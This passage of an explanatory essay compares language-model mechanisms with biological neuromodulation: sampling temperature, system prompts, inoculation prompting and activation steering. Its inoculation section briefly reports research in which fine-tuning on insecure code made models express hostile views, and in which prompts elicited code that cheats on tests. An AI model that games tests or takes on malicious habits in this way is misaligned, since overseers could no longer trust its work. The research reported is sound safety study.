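| Weight change during use | Weights, while the model answers people | Pass |
| Weight change during training | Weights, before release or in later training | Pass, for training only |
| Adaptation within the context | Activations and the key-value cache | Partial |

An animal learns while it acts, and the closest equivalent in a language model is weight change during use. A signal passes if it affects whether, where or how much the weights change while the model is in use. Most language models have fixed weights after training, so no signal inside them can pass this way.

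A signal that controls weight changes during training also meets the criterion strictly, but the score applies to the training process and not to the finished model. Reinforcement learning offers a close parallel to the three-factor rule. In a simple version, the model writes an answer, a program gives it a score, and each weight changes by

Δw = η × (R − b) × g

where R is the score, b is the expected score, and g measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the answer. The difference R − b is the same for every weight, like a global modulator, while g determines which weights change and in which direction. Frémaux and Gerstner derive one of their three-factor rules from this family of methods, known as policy gradients. The match isn't perfect, because calculating g requires information from later layers as well as from the two units that a weight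 connects.

Training on text usually relies on backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, which gives each unit its own error signal. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* therefore classes this signal as specific to each neuron rather than as a global third factor. This makes the signal more like detailed instructions than a modulator.

Nearly anything that alters a model's activations will slightly alter its gradients, so the signal's effect on learning has to be clearly larger than the effect of swapping an ordinary word. A fair test is to run one training step twice from the same weights and on the same examples, changing only the signal. If the two sets of weight changes have the same direction but different sizes, the signal affects how much the model learns. If the changes move to other layers, it affects where the model learns, and if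 they vanish, it affects whether the model learns at all. The same test is needed for prompts and steering used in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

A model can adapt to its context without changing its weights. If a prompt contains several words translated into an invented code, the model can often translate the next word correctly, because attention can draw on the examples in the key-value cache. Mei and colleagues define learning as a system reconfiguring itself to improve at a task through experience, which doesn't require a change in weights. But the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context, whereas the three-factor rule describes a change in the connections. In-context adaptation is more like the slug's repetition priming, in which recent activity temporarily improves performance, so it gets a partial score.

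To qualify for even that, a signal has to change how the model benefits from examples. A researcher could test the invented code with zero, two, four and eight examples, with the signal off and on. Suppose accuracy with the signal off rises from 10% with no examples to 50% with eight. If the signal raises both figures by 10 percentage points, the model is more accurate but gains no more from the examples. If accuracy with the signal on still starts at 10% but reaches 70%, the signal has increased what the model gains from them.

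## Does sampling temperature qualify?

With a sampling temperature of T, which divides every logit, the softmax formula becomes

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

In the earlier example, "stomach", "claws" and "shell" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. A temperature of 0.5 turns these into 4, 2 and 0, and a temperature of 2 turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Temperature | "stomach" | "claws" | "shell" | Entropy |
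|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.6 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.2 bits |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.5 bits |

As T approaches 0, the probability of "stomach" approaches 1. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third.

### Ranking and content

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

p(i) / p(j) = exp((z(i) − z(j)) / T)

If token i has a higher logit than token j, the ratio of i's probability to j's is above 1 at every positive temperature, so their ranking never changes. If the two logits are equal, the ratio is always 1. Temperature therefore has no effect when all the candidates have equal logits, just as a higher gain has no effect on a neuron without input.

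Temperature also does well on the scaling test for telling modulators from drivers. It multiplies every difference between logits by 1/T and adds nothing. Since 1/T is always positive, temperature can't turn evidence for a token into evidence against it.

Temperature doesn't favour any particular direction for the text, although one unusual token can change the course of a long answer. The logits determine the candidate tokens and their order. At an extremely high temperature, all 128,000 or so tokens would become almost equally likely, and the answer would lose its connection to the question. That temperature would be far higher than those in the experiments described below, which go up to 1.8.

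A single temperature clearly passes the modulation criterion, but this result depends on using the same number for the whole vocabulary. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes contextual temperature, a 2020 method that learns a separate temperature for each token in the vocabulary. If "stomach" had a temperature of 2 and "claws" one of 0.5, their logits of 2 and 1 would become 1 and 2, and "claws" would overtake "stomach". Such a set of temperatures could therefore supply content.

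### Doya's proposal

The comparison with neuromodulation comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers often model an animal's choice between actions with the same softmax formula, using the estimated value Q of each action in place of a logit:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Here β is the inverse temperature, 1/T. A high β makes the animal exploit the action with the highest estimated value, and a low β makes it explore the others.

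In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators each control or signal one global quantity in a learning system of this kind. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from the Okinawa institute where he works, gives the pairs:

| Chemical | Quantity | What the quantity does |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error | Compares the outcome with what the animal expected |
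| Serotonin | Discount factor | Sets how much later rewards count |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature | Sets how strongly choices favour the best-rated action |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | Sets how quickly new experience replaces old |

*Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer and Doya, 2003) argues that the inverse temperature β should start low, while the animal doesn't know which actions pay off, and rise as it earns more reward. Engineers often raise β on a fixed schedule, which can't respond to changes in the environment. Schweighofer and Doya therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts β and the other parameters according to the rewards it receives, and they suggest that neuromodulator neurons do something similar. On this proposal, noradrenaline corresponds to an inverse temperature that the system itself adjusts. A sampling temperature in a developer's settings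 file has the same place in the formula, but nothing in the model adjusts it.

There is some evidence that noradrenaline affects β in people. In *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* (O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues, 2025), 19 people with Parkinson's disease took a placebo in one session and, in another, a drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline. When they could win money, the β that best fitted their choices was 2.66 with the placebo and 8.69 with the drug. If two options differed in estimated value by 0.2, that change would raise the chance of choosing the higher-valued one from 63% to 85%. The learning rate showed no clear change. When participants could only lose money or break even, the effect on β was smaller and less certain.

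Doya's pairs are not exclusive, though. *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning* (Plat, Chevallier and colleagues, 2026) links noradrenaline to the learning rate, which Doya assigned to acetylcholine. *Beyond reward learning deficits* describes a drug study in mice in which both raising and lowering dopamine changed how random their choices were. Engineers don't agree on the pairs either. In Fumarola and Ruan's *Mood Manifolds*, a number named after serotonin makes a game-playing program's choice of actions more varied, a role Doya gave to noradrenaline. The evidence that neuromodulators influence β is stronger than the evidence that one particular chemical controls it.

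### A fixed temperature

Temperature acts after the last layer. If the temperature changes while the text stays the same, every layer computes the same thing at every position, so temperature has zero reach, less than even an ordinary word has.

Temperature can affect later computation only through the tokens it helps to select. If the program draws "claws" instead of "stomach", the layers process "claws" in the next forward pass, just as they would if a user had typed the word.

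Sampling temperature fails the broadcast criterion because it acts only on the output of the last layer. It divides about 128,000 logits at every step, but they all come from that single stage of the computation. A learning-rate schedule meets the criterion because it scales weight changes in every layer.

A fixed temperature gets a partial score for persistence, like any other constant setting. It fails on state-dependence because it stays the same regardless of how uncertain the model's predictions are.

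### Temperatures that follow the model's state

A program can instead choose a new temperature as the model writes. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) does this during training, using the entropy H of each next-token prediction:

T = T₀ × (1 + c × (log H − r) / s)

T₀ is a base temperature and c sets the strength of the adjustment. The reference level r and the spread s come from entropies in the previous training step. If T₀ is 1 and c is 0.2, a token whose log-entropy is one unit of spread above the reference gets a temperature of 1.2, and a token one unit below it gets 0.8. The temperature depends on the model's uncertainty, so it meets the state-dependence criterion. But it fails the persistence criterion because the program recalculates it for every token.

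In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model learn to set its own temperature. At each token, a small added network reads the vector from the last layer and calculates the probability of changing the temperature. If the temperature changes, the network draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Otherwise it stays the same. They trained both this network and the language model with rewards for correct answers to maths problems.

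Across six maths benchmarks, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 40.9% with the learned temperature and 39.6% with the best of three fixed temperatures. The learned temperature was higher for harder problems. Within a solution, it tended to rise at words such as "assume" and "consider" and fall during calculations.

The models with a learned temperature also did better than models trained at a fixed temperature of 1 on tests of science, general knowledge and programming, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that the network responds to something broader than the features of maths problems. If the temperature followed difficulty only in maths, it would be weak evidence of a general internal state.

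This temperature has some persistence because the network can keep its value from one token to the next. If the network changes the value with probability c at each token, a value lasts 1/c tokens on average. That is two tokens at the start of training, when c is 0.5, and it would be 50 if training lowered c to 0.02. The 4-billion-weight model also performed better when it could keep a temperature, averaging 50.8% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 47.9% when it had to draw a new one for every token. But the temperature rises and falls repeatedly within a single solution, so a partial score for persistence is fair.

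A learned temperature can also respond to how many tokens the model has left to write. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trained a network to choose between four temperature settings at each token, and one version also received the number of tokens left. The network's choices beat every fixed setting, even without that input.

All of these methods for choosing the temperature still act after the last layer, so none of them improves temperature's score on the broadcast criterion.

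### Neurons that act like a temperature

Some language models have neurons with nearly the same effect as a temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes these "entropy neurons", which are in the last layer's feedforward step. The neurons add a vector to the residual stream in directions that barely affect the logits. This lengthens the stream's vector, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

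In the earlier example of normalisation, an addition to one entry shrank the other two to 38% of their former size. If the logits depended only on those two entries, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become 0.77, 0.38 and 0. Dividing the original logits by a temperature of 2.6 would give the same values.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activity with its average value, first letting the normalisation scale adjust and then holding it fixed. Doing this to six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, changed the model's prediction error much less when the scale was fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference.

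Later work supports the explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to use a constant scale instead of normalisation. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activity of each of the three main entropy neurons with its average had no effect on prediction error. The retrained model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, although they think the loss of these neurons' effect explains only part of that change.

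The model's own computation sets the activity of entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model could predict the second copy with high confidence, but one entropy neuron became more active and limited that confidence. When the researchers held the neuron at its average level from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activity. Repetition can occur in a text on any subject, so the neuron's response to it is good evidence of state-dependence.

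Unlike a true temperature, these neurons can occasionally change which token ranks first. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and asked them to complete the same sentence again. When the researchers held Phi-1.5's 12 entropy neurons at their average activity, its answer switched from "English" to "Japanese". Only 0.4% of answers based on the model's stored knowledge changed to the answer in the text, compared with 0.2% when the researchers did the same to random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the one in the text, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The entropy neurons still meet the criterion for modulation, because they only shift the balance between the text and the stored knowledge, both of which exist without them.

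Tighidet and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 8 billion weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in models before and after they were trained to be assistants. But these neurons act in the last layer, at one position, and the model recalculates their activity for each token, so they meet neither the broadcast nor the persistence criterion.

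### Temperature during training

In reinforcement learning, temperature affects which answers, or rollouts, a language model writes, and so which ones training can reward. Suppose only "shell" earns a reward and the program draws eight times from the three candidates. The chance of drawing "shell" at least once is 12% at a temperature of 0.5, 53% at 1 and 81% at 2. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the logits on any draw, but it can affect how training changes that ranking.

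Temperature can also affect the size of the weight changes. Zhou and colleagues calculate each token's probability at the temperature that produced it. The log-probability of a drawn token then rises with its logit at a rate of (1 − p)/T, where p is the token's probability at temperature T. For "claws", this rate is 1.77 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.35 at a temperature of 2.

A single temperature is unlikely to suit every answer. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) calculated the temperature at which the model would have been most likely to generate each rollout. These temperatures clustered around one value for rollouts that scored above average and a different value for those that scored below.

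*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the temperature separately for each task. A program counts the model's successes and failures on a task to estimate its success rate. It raises the temperature for hard tasks, to encourage variety, and lowers it for easy ones. With a target success rate of 50% and a maximum temperature of 1.5, an estimated success rate of 10% gives a temperature of 1.38, and an estimate of 90% gives 0.72.

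They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the company Alibaba, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None on this puzzle | 20.7% | 76.6% |
| Fixed temperature | 46.5% | 55.0% |
| Adjusted temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% |

The program didn't adjust the temperature during the test, so the 14.6-point gain in single-attempt success came from changes in the weights. The gain was smaller on FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, where single-attempt success rose from 63.7% to 65.0%.

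Raising the temperature for every rollout seems to help less. *TGRL* (2026) reports gains of only 0.5% for a model with 14 billion weights and 1.1% for one with 32 billion. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature to 1.2 after a model's answers had lost most of their variety. Average accuracy on maths tests was 30.9%, compared with 29.4% when training continued at the usual temperature. For a larger model, the figures were 35.9% and 34.3%. Yang and colleagues tested all the models at a temperature of 1, so these differences also reflect changes in the weights. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of fixed temperatures is harder to interpret because they tested each model at the temperature used to train it.

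*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that a sampling temperature of 0.6 can make training fail, while newer models trained stably even at 1.8.

In the three-factor rule, dopamine scales the effect of activity that has already happened. Rollout temperature mostly acts earlier, by changing which answers the model produces and can be rewarded for. It still affects whether and how much the model learns, so it meets the plasticity criterion during training. It doesn't meet the criterion in a finished model, where temperature only reshapes the token probabilities, as *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) points out.

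Oh and colleagues' method also comes closest to Doya's idea of a parameter that follows recent success. Each time a task comes up again, the method reduces the task's old counts by 5% before adding the new results, which gives the counts a time constant of 20 visits. They change slowly compared with the time it takes to write a single batch of answers, so this temperature meets the criteria for both persistence and state-dependence, if the system includes the training program. But each task has its own temperature, so there is no common signal to broadcast.

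### The scores

Temperature meets the one essential criterion for an analogue, so calling it a modulator of the model's choice of tokens is accurate. But it is not a good analogue of a broadcast neuromodulator, because no version of it directly changes the computation that produces the logits.

| Criterion | Fixed temperature | Set from entropy | Learned by the model | Set from recent success | Entropy neurons |
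|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Persistence | Partial | Fail | Partial | Pass | Fail |
| Modulation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| State-dependence | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plasticity | Pass, for training only | Pass, for training only | Pass, for training only | Pass, for training only | Untested |

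## Does a prompt qualify?

Temperature acts after the last layer, but a system prompt such as "Be cautious" passes through every layer.

### The route through attention

The model computes the prompt's keys and values once in each layer and stores them in the key-value cache. Each later token can attend to them, so a prompt at the start of a text can influence every later site.

A later token can also pass on the prompt's influence. After it attends to the prompt, its keys and values in the following layers depend partly on the prompt, and tokens after it can attend to those. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, calls this second route "relay".

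A token's attention to earlier text depends on how well its query matches the stored keys. That match varies between attention heads, much as a neuromodulator's effect depends on the receptor. Attention also varies within a prompt. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examined an instruction of about 1,850 tokens for a labelling task. At three layers, most of the attention went to the opening task description and the closing format rule, and little went to the criteria in between.

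Every ordinary word takes the same route as an instruction, so being able to reach many sites is not enough to meet the broadcast criterion. The sentence "The capital is Paris" matters at the few positions where the text discusses the capital, while "Answer only in French" affects nearly every word of an answer, on any subject. An instruction like this clearly has a wider effect than a single fact, although none of the experiments described here compared the number of affected sites with an ordinary-word control.

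### Stored text and fading influence

The stored keys and values of a prompt stay exactly the same for as long as they remain in the cache. Their influence can still fade, because attention gives out proportions that add up to 1. If a head attended equally to every token, a prompt of P tokens would receive this share of its attention after t further tokens:

share = P / (P + t)

If an attention head attended equally to every token, a 20-token prompt would get 20% of its attention after 80 more tokens, 2% after 980 and 0.2% after 9,980. Real heads don't attend equally, so the actual loss has to be measured.

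Xiang gave small language models pairs of prompts, followed each pair with the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal vectors as they read it. Any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first few layers of the trained models, the difference at position t in the shared text shrank roughly in proportion to t raised to the power −0.55 to −0.7. It faded at about the same rate whether the prompts were two unrelated sentences or differed in only one word.

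A signal that fades this way has no single time constant. With an exponent of 0.6, the difference falls to 25% of its value between the 10th and the 100th token, and to 25% again between the 100th and the 1,000th. The prompt's influence clearly lasts longer than the choice of a single token, and it fades more slowly the longer the prompt has been in the text.

To test whether the shrinking share of attention was the cause, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text. In the last measured layer of a model with 160 million weights, this lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. An equal boost to the first tokens after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. The full boost also raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16%.

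A model with half a billion weights received the system prompt "answer only in French" and wrote 2,048 tokens. A milder boost raised the share of its answers that were entirely in French from 31% to 94%. A model three times the size reached 84% without a boost.

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of this influence. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats falling attention to the prompt in the last layer as a sign that a model is using its instructions less. But Xiang found that in trained models some tokens attract a lot of attention while carrying no information specific to the prompt, so the weights did not predict how fast the prompt's influence faded.

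### Adherence over long conversations

Larger models also follow their instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, with style and format constraints taken from real users' requests. When the first message set one constraint, the average share of answers that followed it fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. The fall was 38% for three constraints given together and 63% for three added one after another. For the best model, the fall with a single constraint was at most 12%. Replacing the constraint with a new one brought the share back to its starting level, but it then fell faster.

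In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in 28-turn conversations with a friend. Judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 at the end. Repeating the full description of the student at intervals slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. The study didn't measure the models' attention to the prompt, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The friend's messages also never restated the role, and the models' general tendency to be agreeable may have worked against it.

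Some of the loss occurs because the model fails to find instructions that it could still follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which requirements accumulated over 20 turns and the share that models met fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 percentage points on average.

The decline isn't always steep or endless. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from their original goals levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) found that system prompts held up as well as the best steering method in a 20-turn test.

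A prompt's influence therefore fades over hundreds of tokens or many turns, and new text can renew it. A slow variable behaves this way, so prompts meet the persistence criterion, which a fixed temperature met only in part.

### Content and manner

Prompts differ most on the modulation criterion. Suppose a story about an invented country comes with one of two system prompts, "The capital is Paris" or "The capital is Lyon", each used half the time. If the user asks for the capital, the answer carries 1 bit of information about which prompt was present. The prompt fails the criterion because it supplies the entire content of the answer, the name of the city.

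Now suppose the two prompts are "Answer briefly" and "Answer at length". If every answer stays on the question's topic and only its length depends on the prompt, the prompt is a modulatory input.

The content test separates these cases by what a prompt contributes once there is a question. Removing the user's task would not separate them reliably. Given an empty message, a model with "The capital is Paris" in its system prompt might offer to help without mentioning Paris. The fact would then seem to need a driving input, as a modulator does, because it has no effect until the user asks a relevant question. With "Answer briefly" in the system prompt instead, the model might make the same offer in fewer words.

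In practice, constraints on manner can apply to many subjects. Canaverde and colleagues kept only constraints that judge models found applicable to at least 70% of a random sample of tasks, and the user asked a different question at every turn. A constraint such as "All responses must be snarky" can't determine the content of 50 different answers.

Many prompts affect both the style and the content of a model's output. The description of the student with ADHD changed the model's style, but it also introduced topics, such as trouble with homework. "Be cautious" can change the tone of an answer or add a specific warning to it. Prompts like these get a partial score.

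A single channel can carry both drive and modulation. Glutamate does both, depending on the receptor. In a transformer, attention handles "Paris" and "briefly" with the same arithmetic, and whether a word drives or modulates depends on what later layers do with the values that attention delivers.

The wording of a text doesn't always reveal its role. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied notes about a user that a program stores and later puts into the model's context. Some of these notes biased how the model used outside tools, although they were not instructions for the task. They pushed the model's activations in the same direction as explicit instructions about behaviour. They also drew attention away from the user's request and the tool's description. Since attention proportions add up to 1, the attention the notes gained came from other text, which weakened the model's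 response to other inputs.

Whether a prompt qualifies also depends on how strongly it acts on the model. A prompt that only sets the manner of the text qualifies at ordinary strength. But when Xiang boosted attention to a system prompt, models sometimes began to repeat the instruction in their answers, so an instruction about manner became part of the content. Similarly, a signal added to a unit can modulate it when weak but drive it when strong.

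### Context as a temporary weight change

A mathematical result seems to bring prompts closer to neuromodulation, since it describes a context as a change in the model's connections. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention step followed by a feedforward step whose first matrix of weights is W. Let a be the output of attention for one token without the prompt, and δ the change that the prompt makes to it. With the prompt, the feedforward step begins by computing W(a + δ). The same result comes from leaving the prompt out and adding this to W:

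ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is exactly what the prompt would have contributed. ΔW has rank one because every row is a multiple of aᵀ. For example, suppose a = (2, 0), δ = (0, 1) and W leaves vectors unchanged. The only non-zero entry of ΔW is then 0.5, and W + ΔW turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), the same result as adding δ to a.

The formula requires a to be nonzero. It also gives a different ΔW for each token, because a and δ differ between tokens. The model never computes these matrices, which describe another calculation that would give the same output. In a full transformer block, where each step adds its result to the residual stream, the equivalent change includes an added vector as well as a matrix. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to those used in steering.

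They checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the task of fitting a straight-line relation to examples, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. In a one-layer model, a single fixed ΔW could approximate the effect of a context on new inputs, and the approximation improved when they fitted ΔW to more examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and later blocks, but leaves analyzing models trained on language to future work.

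This equivalence can't show that a prompt modulates, because it holds for any text. "The capital is Paris" has a ΔW just as "Answer briefly" does. This ΔW also doesn't count as learning in the sense of the three-factor rule, because the model's stored weights never change.

### Text the model writes for itself

A developer's system prompt fails the state-dependence criterion because its wording is the same whether the model's uncertainty is low or high. A user who notices a mistake and types "be more careful" is responding to the model's behaviour, but the user still sets the signal, just as an experimenter sets the dose of proctolin.

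Text that a model writes can also influence its later processing. For example, a model working through a problem might write "I'm not sure about this step, so I should check it". The model's activations produce those words, which then enter the key-value cache and affect what it writes afterwards. The words are like the peptides that the sea slug's motor neurons release, because both come from the circuit they modulate.

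Xiang found evidence of such a loop in the language of the text. Xiang had models freely continue prompts in different languages, then used a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short window of their output. After 512 tokens, the classifier was right 81% of the time for one model and 84% for another, compared with 50% by chance. By then it could no longer detect differences between prompts in detail, phrasing or genre. But when both prompts were followed by the same human-written text, the trace of the prompt's language inside the model faded about as fast as the trace of a one-word change. The likely explanation is that the prompt determined the language of the first few words, and each later word followed the language of the words before it. However, up to a third of the texts from one model switched language partway through.

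This loop keeps the model writing in the same manner, but the text may not track a condition such as uncertainty. A model might write "I'm not sure" out of habit, even about steps it gets right. To find out, a researcher would have to compare such remarks with the model's actual uncertainty on several unrelated subjects.

A second program can supply the missing measurement. In one condition of Leins and colleagues' experiment, a separate model compared the judges' current ratings of the student's 18 symptoms with those from the start of the conversation, then wrote a correction of two to four sentences. This slowed the decline by 87%, far more than any fixed reminder did. The final score was 18.9, compared with 7.6 without help. Using the ratings only to decide when to send a fixed reminder gave no overall advantage over a regular schedule. The benefit seems to have come from adjusting the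 message to the size and kind of the error, though the experiment didn't test the parts of the correction separately.

The combined system meets the state-dependence criterion because its own measurements set the signal, but the model playing the student doesn't meet it alone. Each correction stayed in that model's context for only one reply, so the other program had to send another whenever the score drifted too far.

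### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can affect learning if it is present while the weights change. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but almost never answered in Spanish once the prompt was removed. A prompt about capital letters suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish.

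In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without a prompt, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples carried the Spanish prompt, it reliably answered in French.

The method also works on more serious habits. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this side effect, although the model still learned to write insecure code. The reduction depended on the prompt's meaning, since a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not. This control matters for the plasticity criterion because it shows that the prompt has a larger effect than swapping ordinary words.

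Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the habit less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. The training gradient fits this idea. At a temperature of 1, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the prompt raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1.

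If this is right, prompts that bring out a habit most strongly before training should also protect best against it. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between the two effects in four comparisons. A fifth comparison used a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it write code that cheats on tests, but some still protected against that habit. The protection can also depend on a single word. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution were right, and it became much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to bring out harmful habits, perhaps because the model refuses.

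Inoculation resembles dopamine's gating of learning because a signal present during training changes what the model learns from the same examples. But M in the three-factor rule multiplies the change in every connection by the same amount, whereas an inoculation prompt reduces the learning of one habit and still allows another to be learned. The prompt also changes the model's prediction, and so the error, instead of scaling the weight change afterwards. It doesn't fully prevent learning either, since Tan and colleagues could bring back the suppressed behaviour with certain system prompts, which suggests that the model had learned to show it only in some contexts. The prompt therefore affects both how much the model learns and where it applies what it learns, so it meets the plasticity criterion, but only for training.

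### The scores for prompts

| Criterion | Content prompt | Manner prompt | Manner note written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Fail | Pass | Pass, for later text |
| Persistence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Modulation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| State-dependence | Fail | Fail | Partial |
| Plasticity | Untested | Pass, for training only | Untested |

A manner prompt is a better analogue of a broadcast neuromodulator than temperature is, because it changes the computation inside the layers. Its main shortcoming is that someone outside the model sets it. A note the model writes about its own manner partly fixes this, but most of what a model writes for itself is not about manner. An intermediate result such as "the total is 340" is content, so it does not meet the modulation criterion even though the model produced it.

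## Does a direction injected into the activations qualify?

A prompt influences a model through words. Steering skips the words and adds a vector directly to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Injecting a direction changes the vector h at one layer and token position to h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. To find v, researchers usually run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as formal and informal answers, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. If formal answers averaged (2, 5) at some layer and informal ones (1, 1), v would be (1, 4). With α at 0.5, the injection would change a token's vector from (3, 0) to (3.5, 2).

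*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls steering "a form of artificial neuromodulation". It compares steering to serotonin and argues that steering changes the gain of a model's internal control variables without rewriting the model's knowledge.

### The vector's route

In a model with 40 layers, a program that adds the direction v just before layer 20, at all 1,000 positions of a text, can affect layers 20 to 40 at every position. If each layer at each position counts as one site, that is 21,000 of the 40,000 sites, or 52.5%. One number, α, sets the strength at all of them, so they share a common signal, as the broadcast criterion requires.

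Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what later layers do with such a vector. They studied vectors that make a model refuse or accept requests, in three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Nearly all of the most important connections led into the attention values, the feedforward steps and the final logits, rather than the attention queries or keys. Freezing every attention score at its unsteered level reduced steering performance by only 8.83%.

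Queries and keys determine how strongly a token draws on each earlier token, so they are an obvious place for a transformer to change its gain on different inputs. These vectors mostly didn't affect that weighting and instead changed what the tokens passed on. They could still have changed the gain in the feedforward steps, where an added signal can push a unit past its threshold, and vectors for other behaviours may work differently. But *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding a steering vector to the stored values in the key-value cache worked, while an attempt that also changed the keys cut the coherence of the output to 27%.

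### When the vector supplies the content

In the example of the crab's teeth, the logits were 2 for "stomach", 1 for "claws" and 0 for "shell". Suppose an injected vector adds 3 to the logit of "shell" only. The probability of "shell" rises from 0.09 to 0.67, which makes it the most likely word. No temperature could put "shell" first. Even if the input had favoured none of the words, leaving all three logits equal, the vector would have raised the probability of "shell" to 0.91. The vector needs no support from the input, so it is driving the output.

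Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers amplified a direction that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then talked about the bridge.

An injected vector can also replace an input to the next step of a calculation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to write down a running state as it read a series of moves. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar random edits.

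Directions for a manner of writing are better candidates. Xenos and colleagues steered models towards emotions during everyday writing tasks, such as a story about someone going grocery shopping, and the task still determined the subject. The average emotion rating for Qwen3-8B rose from 19.7 to 80.1 out of 100, at strengths that kept its scores for fluency and for staying on task above 85.

However, a vector can encode more than the concept it is named after. In another experiment, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their example texts from a single cluster of topics. A direction built from simple averages then pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction). Their method, which filters out variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, reduced this to 0.07. Someone who injects an unfiltered "formality" vector may also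 be injecting a topic such as law or banking.

### Six states in five models

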